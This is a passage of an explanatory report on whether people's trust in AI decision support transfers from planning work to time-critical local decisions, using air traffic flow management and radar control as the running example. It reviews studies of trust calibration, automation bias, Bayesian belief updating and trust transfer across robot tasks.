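# Does trust in AI decision support carry over from planning to time-critical local decisions?

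## What does it mean for trust to carry over between levels of authority?

Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the authority to decide. Air traffic services, armed forces and hospitals use it, increasingly in the form of AI, at several levels of operational authority, from people planning over a wide area down to the individual who acts on the spot. People who plan with an AI system may come to trust it. That trust may or may not extend to AI advice for someone who has only seconds or minutes to decide, whether or not the advice deserves it.

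In air traffic management, an AI tool could advise either the flow manager who plans the next day's traffic or a controller who keeps aircraft apart. The flow manager compares tomorrow's expected flights with the number that each sector, a block of airspace under one controller or a small team, can handle. If a sector would have too many, she delays some departures or routes flights around it. The next day, a controller in one of those sectors sees two aircraft converging at the same altitude. She must turn, climb or descend one of them before they come closer than the required minimum, which in cruising airspace is usually five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

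| | Flow manager (planning level) | Controller (local level) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Hours, sometimes days | Minutes, at times seconds |
| Area | Many sectors and a day's flights | Two aircraft in one sector |
| Who bears the consequences of an error | Airlines and passengers, mostly through delay; controllers, through overload | Everyone aboard the two aircraft, and the controller who gave the instruction |
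| Feedback | The next day, mixed with the effects of weather and other people's changes | Within minutes, on the screen |
| Undoing the act | Usually possible until the flights depart | Possible only while enough distance remains |

The controller gets feedback quickly, but she can't always tell from it whether the advice was necessary. If she follows unnecessary advice to turn an aircraft, the two aircraft pass safely, and she never learns that they would have done so without the turn.

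### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. The flow manager trusts her tool if she expects its plan to keep tomorrow's sectors within capacity. Reliance is what a person does with the system. The controller relies on her tool when she gives the turn it recommends, or when she stops scanning for conflicts because the tool scans for them too.

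Trust does not always determine whether people use a system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research up to that time, describes a chain in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude, so an operator may trust an automated function and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. A controller who passes over the tool's advice may distrust it, or she may have run out of time.

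Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is at the task. If the tool correctly forecasts nine sector overloads in ten and the flow manager expects it to get about nine right, her trust is well calibrated. Lee and See call trusting a system too much overtrust, which leads people to use automation where they should not, and trusting it too little distrust, which leads them not to use good automation.

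Over-reliance means following or depending on a system where it is wrong or less reliable than the alternative, as when the controller follows the tool's recommended turn although her own reading of the radar would have been a better guide. One cause is automation bias, which means giving a system's output too much weight. In an error of commission, the controller acts on wrong advice, for instance by turning an aircraft towards a third one that is plainly visible on her screen. In an error of omission, she misses a conflict because the tool did not flag it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deference to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. That description fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, which often occur because nobody looked for the evidence.

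The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, or that is better than one's own judgement. A flow manager shows it when she discards a rerouting plan that she would have accepted from a colleague.

A tool that sometimes errs may still be better than the alternative, and Lee and See point out that relying on one can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad. One near miss is therefore weak evidence of whether a controller's general level of trust was too high. Judging that requires a record of many decisions, including the ones where nothing happened.

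### What a change of level puts under strain

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to judge whether trust is appropriate. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. It is poor if, for example, a tool's accuracy drops from 95 to 60 per cent and the controller's trust barely changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust attaches to a particular function or mode of a system rather than to the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment.

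Whether trust carries over between levels depends first on its functional specificity, meaning how far a person trusts each of a tool's functions separately. If trust were perfectly specific, a person's opinion of a tool's forecasts of sector load would not affect their opinion of its advice on separating aircraft. Lee and See report something like this from early trust research using simulated process plants, where a fault in one automatic control unit did not lower operators' trust in similar units that worked independently. This is evidence that trust does not spread indiscriminately, but it concerns the loss of trust after a fault, among units doing much the same kind of work. Lee and See add that the degree of specificity depends on the information operators receive and on their goals. A controller on her first day with an advisory tool has no experience of its local advice, so if she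 has heard that it works well for planning, she may have only that to judge it by.

Temporal specificity matters because trust has inertia. Lee and See describe the response of trust to a fault with a first-order differential equation. The simplest of that kind is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is the person's trust, $C$ is the trust that the system's current capability would justify, and $\tau$ is a time constant. After a sudden fall in $C$, the person closes about 63 per cent of the gap in the first interval of length $\tau$, then 63 per cent of what is left in the next. A time-series model with this sort of lag accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance in the experiments that Lee and See cite. A flow manager whose trust adjusts over several days can keep up with a tool that slowly gets better or worse. Suppose instead that thunderstorms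 push aircraft off their usual routes and the controller's tool, built around those routes, degrades within ten minutes. Trust that takes days to adjust will be wrong for the whole storm.

Hoff and Bashir's model, also standard in this field, sorts trust by its origin. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation before any contact with a particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes situational trust as specific to one situation at one time and dependent on factors such as the user's self-confidence, the weather and the manoeuvre under way. Learned trust comes from experience. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* splits it into initial learned trust, which a person has before using a system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

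Trust transfer is a change in trust in a system at one task or level, caused by experience with a system at another. A correlation between trust ratings at the two levels cannot establish it, because a person's general disposition to trust machines stays more or less the same from planning to local decisions. Someone inclined to trust machines will probably report high trust in both a planning tool and a separation tool, so a survey would show the two ratings to be correlated even if neither had affected the other.

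Situational trust is affected most, because nearly every row of the table above changes at once. Dynamic learned trust, built up over months of use at the planning desk, becomes initial learned trust at the radar screen, where local experience has yet to correct it. This starting point can have lasting effects because, in Lee and See's account, trust and reliance form a loop. People must usually rely on automation to see how it performs, and what they see changes their trust. A small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to switch the automation on and grow more confident in it, while another stays with manual control and learns nothing about it.

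### Three routes from one level to the other

Experience at the planning level could affect a local decision in three ways. This division is specific to this report and is not an established classification.

The same person may use the same system for a new task. A supervisor who has planned sector openings with an AI tool for a year might return to a radar position and find the same tool offering advice on conflicts. She would know the tool first-hand, but only from using it for planning. Such cases may become more common if organisations have fewer levels of authority. In a later review, *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) name flatter organisational hierarchies as one of two trends motivating their work, along with increasingly capable automation.

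Or the same person may use a different system. The supervisor's radar position might have a conflict tool from another manufacturer, built with different data and methods, that resembles the planning tool only in being labeled AI. The planning tool's record is then informative about the new tool only to the extent that the two systems are alike, and a user may have no way of knowing how alike they are. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* examines a similar case outside air traffic, the transfer of trust between automated vehicles on the road and on the sidewalk.

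In the remaining case, a different person hears of the benefit from others. For example, a controller who has never used the planning tool learns from flow managers or her employer that it cut delays. Reputation is an ordinary source of learned trust, as *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* notes, and it can change behaviour as well as opinion. Lee and See describe an experiment on warning signals by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, in which false alarms generally made people slower to respond, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. Lee and See also report, from research on trust between people, that the influence of hearsay depends on how closely people are connected and on whether the listener can relate the situations described to her own. A controller who knows how flow management works can therefore judge what that desk's praise means for her own work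 better than a newcomer, who may hear only that "the AI" is good.

Flow management and radar control are separate jobs, often held by different people. Hearsay therefore probably matters more in air traffic management than in a small military unit or an ambulance service, where one person may plan in the morning and act in the afternoon.

### When the trust would be deserved

An AI system's reliability in planning justifies trusting it with local decisions only to the extent that it predicts reliability in those decisions. The transfer of trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, though it can speed adoption and breed complacency.

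How well a tool's success at one task predicts its success at another depends on the system and the two tasks, and the link can be weak. An airliner at cruising speed covers about eight nautical miles a minute. A tool that forecasts when each flight will enter a sector, with a typical error of one minute, works very well for planning because the flow manager wants to know how many aircraft will arrive in a given hour, and small errors on single flights hardly change that count. For the controller, the same error amounts to about eight miles, which is more than the distance she has to keep between aircraft. The tool's success in planning therefore gives her no reason to expect it to succeed at keeping aircraft apart.

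The link can also be strong. If both functions use the same flight plans and wind forecast, months of good planning are some evidence that those inputs are sound. A tool may also do better locally than in planning, since an aircraft's position is easier to predict five minutes ahead than a day ahead. In that case, distrust could carry over from planning and lead the controller to doubt sound local advice, just as a good reputation might lead the controller to accept bad advice.

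Whether trust carries over also depends on what it is based on. Lee and See distinguish three grounds: performance, meaning what the automation has achieved; process, meaning how it works; and purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A record of performance is specific to the task that produced it. An understanding of process carries over better, because a person who knows how a tool reaches its recommendations can work out where they will fail. Purpose may be a reason against carrying trust over, since people who use a planning tool to separate aircraft are not using it as its designers intended.

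Trust in a tool that has done well in planning may or may not carry over to time-critical local decisions, and it may or may not be warranted there, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Planning record is a good guide to local reliability | Planning record is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Trust carries over | The controller uses a sound aid from the first day | The controller follows unproven advice or drops her own checks, and risks over-reliance |
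| Trust does not carry over | The controller leaves a good aid unused, from algorithm aversion or plain unfamiliarity | The controller keeps her own checks, as she should |

In practice the columns overlap, because a record that is a fair guide in calm weather can be a poor one in storms. The last outcome is also easy to misread, because a manager who has seen the tool succeed in planning may mistake a controller's well-founded caution for resistance to change.

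An observer cannot tell the outcomes apart by counting how often controllers accept advice. A controller who takes the recommended turn may trust the tool, or she may doubt it and have no time to work out another solution. Distinguishing these cases requires separately measuring what she says she trusts, what she does with the advice, and whether the advice was right.

No known study has made those measurements across the two levels by giving people experience with an AI aid in planning and then testing how it affects their trust and decisions when time is short. Simpler comparisons were also slow to appear. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, observed that earlier studies of particular settings had not compared trust between domains of technology within the same study. The nearest evidence is indirect. It comes from trials with air traffic staff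 in Spain, which took place in a similar setting, and from an experiment that used a similar method to study what people believe about an AI across several tasks.

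## Do people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next?

People who start a new task with a familiar AI usually keep some of their earlier opinion of it. It is harder to tell how much of that opinion comes from experience with the AI rather than from a general attitude to machines. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults three unrelated tasks with one simulated AI assistant and tracked how accurate they thought it was. Earlier experiments had found spillover between separate algorithms, but this one kept the same assistant throughout, as would be the case for a supervisor who moves from planning to a radar position with the same tool.

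Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar (worse than guessing, since the questions were yes-or-no), 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants. The researchers assigned the six possible task orders at random, so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

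In each round, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or delegate it to the AI, without first seeing the AI's answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own if they had given one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The experiment therefore recorded belief, delegation and correctness separately. However, a controller sees the recommended turn before deciding whether to give it, so delegating in this experiment was a bigger step than taking advice.

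### How much carried over

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. This is the main result, but other estimates in the appendix change how it should be interpreted.

| Predictor of the starting belief in the next task | Rise in starting belief for each 10 points |
|---|---|
| Final belief in the previous task, main model | 3.0 |
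| Final belief in the previous task, all observations pooled | 4.3 |
| Final belief in the previous task, comparing each participant only with themselves | 0.4 (not significant) |
| The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task | 0.9 |

The rise of 3 to 4 points may partly reflect people's general disposition to trust machines. In the experiment, starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation. Most of the effect disappears when participants are compared only with themselves, which removes such stable differences between people.

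That within-person estimate is probably too low, however, because each participant made only two moves between tasks and the middle task counts in both. Someone who happens to start the middle task with an unusually high belief will probably finish it with a high one too. If they then start the last task with a more ordinary belief, that lowers the estimate of carry-over.

The AI's actual accuracy gives a cleaner test of trust transfer, because the order of the tasks was random. Participants who had just seen the AI get 90 per cent right started the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than if they had seen it get 30 per cent right (60 points of accuracy at 0.9 per 10), which is a modest effect. But the AI was always bad at grammar and good at pictures, so something else about those tasks may have affected people's expectations.

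Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of beliefs between tasks as the rational benchmark, which is too strict for tasks that share data and methods. In this experiment, though, carrying a belief over often misled people, because a participant who had just done the grammar task would expect little of the AI on the picture task, where it was most accurate. Participants could tell little from the tasks themselves about how accurate the AI would be. After adjustment for the previous belief, average starting beliefs differed by less than 3 points between tasks on which the AI's accuracy differed by up to 60 points.

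Beliefs also affected delegation, and so did self-confidence. In the paper's abstract, self-confidence reduces delegation even when belief is held constant, but in the introduction it does not. The results support the abstract. In a model containing both, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, both highly significant. Ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21 per cent, and 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14 per cent. An experienced controller could therefore keep a high opinion of a tool she used for planning and still seldom rely on it at the radar, because she trusts her own reading more.

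### How quickly experience corrects a belief

A mistaken belief that carries over does little harm if experience at the new task soon corrects it. To measure the speed of correction, Biswas and colleagues compared participants with a standard statistical rule, the Beta-Binomial model. It represents a belief by two numbers: the expected accuracy $m_0$ and the number of past observations $n_0$ that the belief is worth. After $s$ correct answers in $n$ new ones, the belief should be

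$$m_n = \frac{n_0 m_0 + s}{n_0 + n}$$

The model simply pools old and new observations. A belief worth many observations moves slowly, and one worth few moves fast.

At the start of each task, the researchers asked participants what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. They inferred $n_0$ from the gap between the two replies, which equals $1/(n_0+1)$ in the model, so a wider gap means a more loosely held belief. After each answer, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own replies implied they should (0.52 of the Bayesian step, or 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules for including data).

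The true figure may be somewhat higher. The strictest analysis used only 3,430 belief changes, about half as many as the most inclusive one, because many replies to the hypothetical questions failed its quality checks. Random error in the remaining replies would also pull the estimate below 1, even if everyone updated perfectly. Still, slow updating is an old finding in psychology, and it fits the inertia that Lee and See described in operators' trust.

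In an invented example, a controller comes to a new advisory tool believing that it is right 90 per cent of the time, and she gives that belief the weight of 20 past observations, 18 right and 2 wrong. The tool then gets 7 of its first 10 pieces of advice right. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate falls to 25/30, or about 83 per cent. If she adjusts only half as far, it falls to about 87 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the weight of 20 observations given to her starting belief. If that belief comes from the planning desk, she has to decide how many local observations her experience there is worth, because the formula doesn't supply that number. The next table keeps the starting belief at 0.90 and the new record at 7 right out of 10.

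| Local observations that the planning record counts for | Belief after a full Bayesian step | Belief after a half-size step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

If a controller counts a year of good planning as equal to 200 local observations, ten actual local observations will barely change her estimate of the tool's local reliability. If she counts the year as only two, a full Bayesian update on those ten will bring her estimate close to the tool's recent record.

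Where local decisions are rare, slow updating can last for weeks. Suppose the tool's true local accuracy is 70 per cent, and she again starts at 0.90 with a belief worth 20 observations and gets one piece of advice per shift. On average, a Bayesian would need about 7 shifts to come down to 0.85, and someone who moves half as far on the same evidence would need 20. These figures assume she always learns whether the advice was right. If she could tell only one time in four, because an unnecessary turn looks the same afterwards as a necessary one, the figures would rise to about 27 and 80 shifts. Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after every round and still updated slowly.

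### What people infer from one answer to another

Biswas and colleagues measured how a general impression, built up over ten rounds, affects the next task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and let them revise their estimate. They call the rule people use to revise their estimates the human generalisation function, $b(x \mid x', f)$, which gives a person's belief that model $f$ will get question $x$ right after seeing its answer to question $x'$.

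For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore began choosing pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision, and collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. They trained a small language model to predict which pairs would lead people to revise. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a simple rule that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. So the subject of the questions affects whether people revise, in a fairly predictable way. For example, the model predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic.

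This result can be reconciled with the finding that beliefs carry over between grammar and travel planning, because a single answer is much weaker evidence than ten scored rounds. Together, the two results suggest that people draw on whatever seems related and otherwise rely on an overall impression. Forecasting sector loads and separating aircraft would probably seem related to most people, since both concern the same aircraft and airspace, whether or not a tool's skill at one predicts its skill at the other.

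A more capable system can produce worse results when people choose where to use it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, so its user sensibly gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics, uses it for everything, and gets more wrong answers than the user of the weaker model. Similarly, an upgrade that improves a tool's planning could make local decisions worse if it leads controllers to rely on the tool for separation.

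The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models, scoring each by how well its answers matched the confidence people would place in it. GPT-4 scored best when people needed to be only 50 per cent confident before using a model, but worst when they needed to be 99 per cent confident, as they might where mistakes are serious. The differences at the 99 per cent level were small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model), the models are several generations old, and the confidence figures came from the trained predictor. This is therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the calculus example doesn't depend on any particular model.

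An AI's strengths can also be more uneven than people expect. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions another agent had got right. The agent was an AI for some workers and a person for others, and the researchers chose AIs whose scores roughly matched the people's in each topic. Over 16 sets, two thirds of the workers saw the agent's actual score after each estimate.

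Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They used it to infer the ability a worker attributes to someone else from the worker's estimates of that person's or AI's score. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single general ability, so the workers noticed strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the AI's abilities to be highly correlated across topics, much more so than a person's, although the actual scores of the AI and of people varied between topics in nearly the same way.

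Feedback did not correct this. Workers paired with a low-scoring AI lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round, even in mathematics and video games, where they had on average underestimated it at first. By the end, their estimates for each topic still had not reached the AI's true scores. If controllers reason in the same way, a run of bad traffic forecasts could lower their opinion of conflict advice that is already better than they had assumed.

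An AI's record may also affect its influence more than a person's record does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed 5 of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. A helpful track record made language models more persuasive, and this effect was larger than it was for human advisers. But the questions were all of one general kind, so the experiment tests the effect of a good record only within a task.

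### Do failures count for more than successes?

In most studies, one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one they had not. For each pair, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and chose again. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on whether the participant's own choices were right, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points, roughly three times as much.

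A perfect Bayesian would also show this imbalance, which people often take as a sign of bias. In the Beta-Binomial model, a new observation moves a belief in proportion to how far it departs from what the person expected. If someone expects an aid to be right 75 per cent of the time, an error should move their belief three times as far as a correct answer. If they expect 90 per cent, it should move nine times as far. A trust rating isn't a probability, so the model only roughly matches the results of Yang and colleagues, but the imbalance alone does not prove that their participants overreacted.

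Participants in the same experiment also judged the aid partly by the final outcome, which is harder to defend as rational because the outcome was partly their own doing. When the aid contradicted a participant's correct first choice, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant followed the aid and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 if they kept their choice, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. If this also holds at work, a tool with the same error rate at both levels could lose more trust at the radar screen than at the planning desk. Following one bad recommendation at the radar screen may bring two aircraft close together, while a colleague may correct a bad plan before anyone flies it.

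*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated learning rates, which describe how strongly an outcome changes a person's trust, for AIs that expressed different degrees of confidence in their answers. With an overconfident AI, people's general trust changed more after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). In another condition it changed less after errors (0.14) than after correct answers (0.51), and in two further conditions the rates were more even. People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that were most informative about that particular AI. A tool that presents every recommendation with the same certainty may therefore lose trust faster than one that shows when it is uncertain, though these experiments did not test this with operational tools.

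Errors also reduce people's later use of a system, but by less than one might expect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates people had just seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents while the expected value fell by 20. Success also depended on the instructions that participants wrote, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

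The kind of error people see may also matter. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge an AI by human standards of difficulty, so failing at something easy for humans badly damages its reputation. Results from Vafa and colleagues' trained predictor suggest the same. But Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in bids between people who saw errors on simple diagrams and people who saw errors on complex ones. An error on an easy task may therefore change what people think of a system without changing whether they keep using it.

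### From online tasks to operational decisions

Most of these participants worked online for small sums. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, good performance could earn a bonus of up to £3, and the worst consequence of wrongly trusting the AI was losing some of it. Experiments with household robots and driving come closer to physical risk. Participants also moved between kinds of question while always having the same authority to decide, and their choices affected nobody else.

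These differences could make carryover stronger or weaker. A year at a planning desk might supply hundreds of observations, making a supervisor's opinion of the tool much harder to give up than a belief formed over ten rounds. But a controller knows her own sector far better than an online participant knows art history or travel planning, and she is responsible for the aircraft in it. Both are reasons for her to check local advice more carefully, however highly she thinks of the tool.

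## Does transfer depend on how similar, hard or risky the new task is?

The Beta-Binomial formula does not specify how much a tool's planning record should count at the radar screen. Experiments with robots suggest that people judge this partly by how similar the two tasks look and partly by which one looks harder. The evidence on similarity is better than the evidence on difficulty. When researchers moved people to a new setting, they found almost no transfer of trust.

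### Similar tasks and easier tasks

In *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, Soh, Shu and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a machine at work in two settings. In a mock apartment, a real robot picked up objects or navigated the room. In virtual reality, a self-driving car parked or drove through junctions. Participants sorted each setting's 12 tasks by kind and difficulty, then watched the machine attempt two tasks of the same kind and difficulty and either succeed at both or fail at both. Before and after watching, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

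People trusted the robot about as much with household tasks they had not seen it do as with those they had, if the tasks were of the same kind. The average gap in trust between seen and unseen tasks was 0.28 points within a category and 1.78 points across categories. For example, someone who had watched the robot pick up a bottle would trust it about equally with a can, but might trust it much more or much less to cross a room full of people. The driving tasks showed the same pattern.

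Ratings also changed for the other kind of task, though by less, and Soh and colleagues conclude that some trust transfers between categories. That conclusion is less secure because they measure change as the absolute difference between two ratings, so a move from 4 to 5 and a move from 5 to 4 both count as 1. Random variation in people's ratings would therefore produce an average change above zero, and the study had no comparison group that rated the tasks twice without watching anything, which would have measured that variation. The larger change within categories is better evidence of transfer, because random variation should affect both kinds of task about equally.

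Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the machine. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other kind. If the same holds for air traffic tools, asking flow managers how much they trust "the AI" would reveal little about how far they would trust its advice on separating aircraft.

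After a success, trust also seemed to transfer more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, trust after a successful demonstration differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 1.25 points for an easier task and 2.43 points for a harder one. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for household tasks, but their printed averages (2.0 for easier tasks, 0.5 for harder ones) show the opposite, probably because the two were swapped. Failures appeared to carry over more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was not significant. Only about half the participants saw successes. The gaps may also have existed before the demonstrations, since people expect less of a machine at a hard task whatever they have just watched.

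Even so, we would expect this pattern from a sensible observer. As an invented example, suppose a user thinks of ability as a single scale from 0 to 1, has no idea where a tool falls on it, and assumes the tool can do any task whose difficulty is below its ability. The easier task has a difficulty of 0.4 and the harder one 0.7.

| What the user sees | Task she then has to judge | Expected chance of success before | After |
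|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the easier task | Harder | 30% | 50% |
| Failure at the easier task | Harder | 30% | 0% |
| Success at the harder task | Easier | 60% | 100% |
| Failure at the harder task | Easier | 60% | 43% |

### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues turned their findings into a model in which a person has a different level of trust for every task, instead of one level for the machine. Each task $x$ has a hidden score, and a curve converts the score into trust between 0 and 1. The person is unsure of all the scores, but believes that similar tasks have similar ones. A Gaussian process expresses this mathematically. It gives every task an expected score and a degree of uncertainty, and gives every pair of tasks a number for how closely their scores go together:

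$$k(x, x') = e^{-d(x,x')^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two tasks on a map that the model learns from people's ratings and the wording of the task descriptions. For identical tasks, $d$ is 0 and $k$ is 1. When the person first sees the machine succeed or fail at one task, the expected score for any other task moves $k$ times as far as the score for the task she saw.

In the model, a supervisor can also learn only a limited amount about a tool's performance on one task from a long record on another. Even knowing its planning score exactly would remove only a share $k^2$ of her uncertainty (measured as variance) about its local score.

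| Distance between the tasks | Share of a first change in score that carries over | Most uncertainty that a planning record could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

The Beta-Binomial model sets no limit on how much a planning record can count. In the Gaussian process, if the two tasks are a distance of 1 apart, even a whole career at the planning desk would still leave 86 per cent of a supervisor's uncertainty about the local advice. The distances in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured how similar users think forecasting sector loads is to separating aircraft.

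This formula can't produce the effect of difficulty, because $k$ is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues therefore gave the model imaginary past observations, the same for everyone, so that tasks people assume to be hard could start with low trust. They tested the model on participants whose data had not been used to fit it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.161 for household tasks and 0.176 for driving, compared with 0.182 and 0.208 for a model with a single level of trust. This gain is modest. Adding a neural network to correct the Bayesian updates improved the predictions slightly more.

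After a robot had steered around obstacles in a room, the model mistakenly predicted trust of 0.83 in its ability to "Navigate to the moon", because the descriptions shared a word. People would not make that mistake, but they may make milder ones. For example, a controller could assume that two functions are more similar than they are because both are called "traffic prediction".

### Ability and appetite for risk

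*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) separated people's beliefs about what a machine can do from their beliefs about the risks it will take. Its 400 participants, recruited online, played a game with a simulated drone. Half believed that a robot was choosing where the drone went, and half believed that another player was, but software made the choices in both cases.

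Participants first played five rounds of searching for targets and saw the results. They then played three rounds each of mapping and fire-fighting without seeing the results. Mapping needed the same skill as searching (taking photographs in bad weather) but involved no choice between a safe and a risky location. Fire-fighting kept that choice but needed a new skill. In every round, participants could leave the decision to the drone or give up points to take control.

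Among people who thought they were playing with a robot, beliefs about its ability changed less between searching and mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17). Beliefs about its risk-taking changed more between searching and mapping (0.22) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.16). These differences are small, but they fit the idea that people carry over whichever part of their opinion seems relevant to the new task.

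Participants' reported overall trust did not fully explain when they delegated. A model that also included their beliefs about ability and risk predicted their choices better. When participants thought the drone would take risks, those who preferred the risky location were more willing to delegate, and cautious participants were less willing. Participants also reported more trust in the supposed human player than in the robot, yet did not delegate to the human significantly more often.

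A controller could therefore accept that a planning tool is very capable and still reject its advice on separation. If its designers built it to reduce delay, she may suspect it will recommend tighter spacing than she would choose.

### Moving to a new setting

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) changed the surroundings between tasks, whereas the experiments above kept them much the same. In virtual reality, 26 people spent three minutes on a spaceship telling a robot which damaged tubes to repair. They then moved to a warehouse with the same robot and ten new tasks. For each task, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it from 1 to 5, and decided whether to assign the task to the robot or do it themselves. A control group of 25 saw only the warehouse.

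Working with the robot on the spaceship made almost no difference. The median trust rating across all tasks was 3.40 among people who had worked with it and 3.30 in the control group, and the groups did not differ significantly in the tasks they assigned. The exception was fixing broken equipment, for which median trust was 3.5 among people who had worked with the robot and 2 in the control group. Those who had worked with the robot had seen it use a welding tool that was not visible in the warehouse, so they may simply have known more about its equipment.

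Law and colleagues then gave 29 new participants a faulty robot. During training it misheard a destination, said a damaged tube was undamaged, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Median trust in the warehouse was 3.35, which did not differ significantly from either earlier group. The new participants also trusted the robot to fix equipment more than the control group did. These results count against the idea that distrust carries over strongly. But the robot recovered from each fault within moments and had no scripted faults after training, so participants may have left the spaceship with little reason for distrust.

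In a third study, 52 people watched online videos of the robot doing one warehouse task, rated their trust in it for another, and later rated how similar the two tasks were. Each person did this for four pairs of tasks. Overall, similarity did not predict trust. When the researchers plotted each person's answers separately, they found a positive relationship between similarity and trust for 12 people, a negative one for 23 and none for 17. They conclude that transfer depends on the individual and not on the tasks or the setting.

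Four data points per person are too few to support that conclusion. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, half of all samples of four will show a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Chance alone could therefore produce a similar mix of people. The study also collected no ratings before the videos, so it could not distinguish a change in trust from an opinion people already held about the second task.

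Small samples may also explain the missing effect in virtual reality. With about 25 people per group, a difference would have needed to be roughly 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. Averaging over ten tasks also made a difference harder to find, because only three resembled work the robot had done on the spaceship, and Soh and colleagues' account implies that trust in the robot should have changed little for the other seven.

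Short exposure is a weaker explanation, because Soh and colleagues found effects after only two demonstrations. But their method may have made those effects easier to find. People who answer the same question just before and just after a demonstration may take the repetition as a hint to change their answer.

Law and colleagues suggest that the setting may create trust. People usually put a robot somewhere because it can do the work there, so a robot's presence in a warehouse implies that it can do warehouse tasks. A controller may similarly reason that her employer would not have installed a tool at the radar unless someone had checked it. Her trust could then be high from the first day for reasons unrelated to the tool's planning record, and researchers surveying her could easily mistake it for trust transfer.

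### Stakes and reversibility

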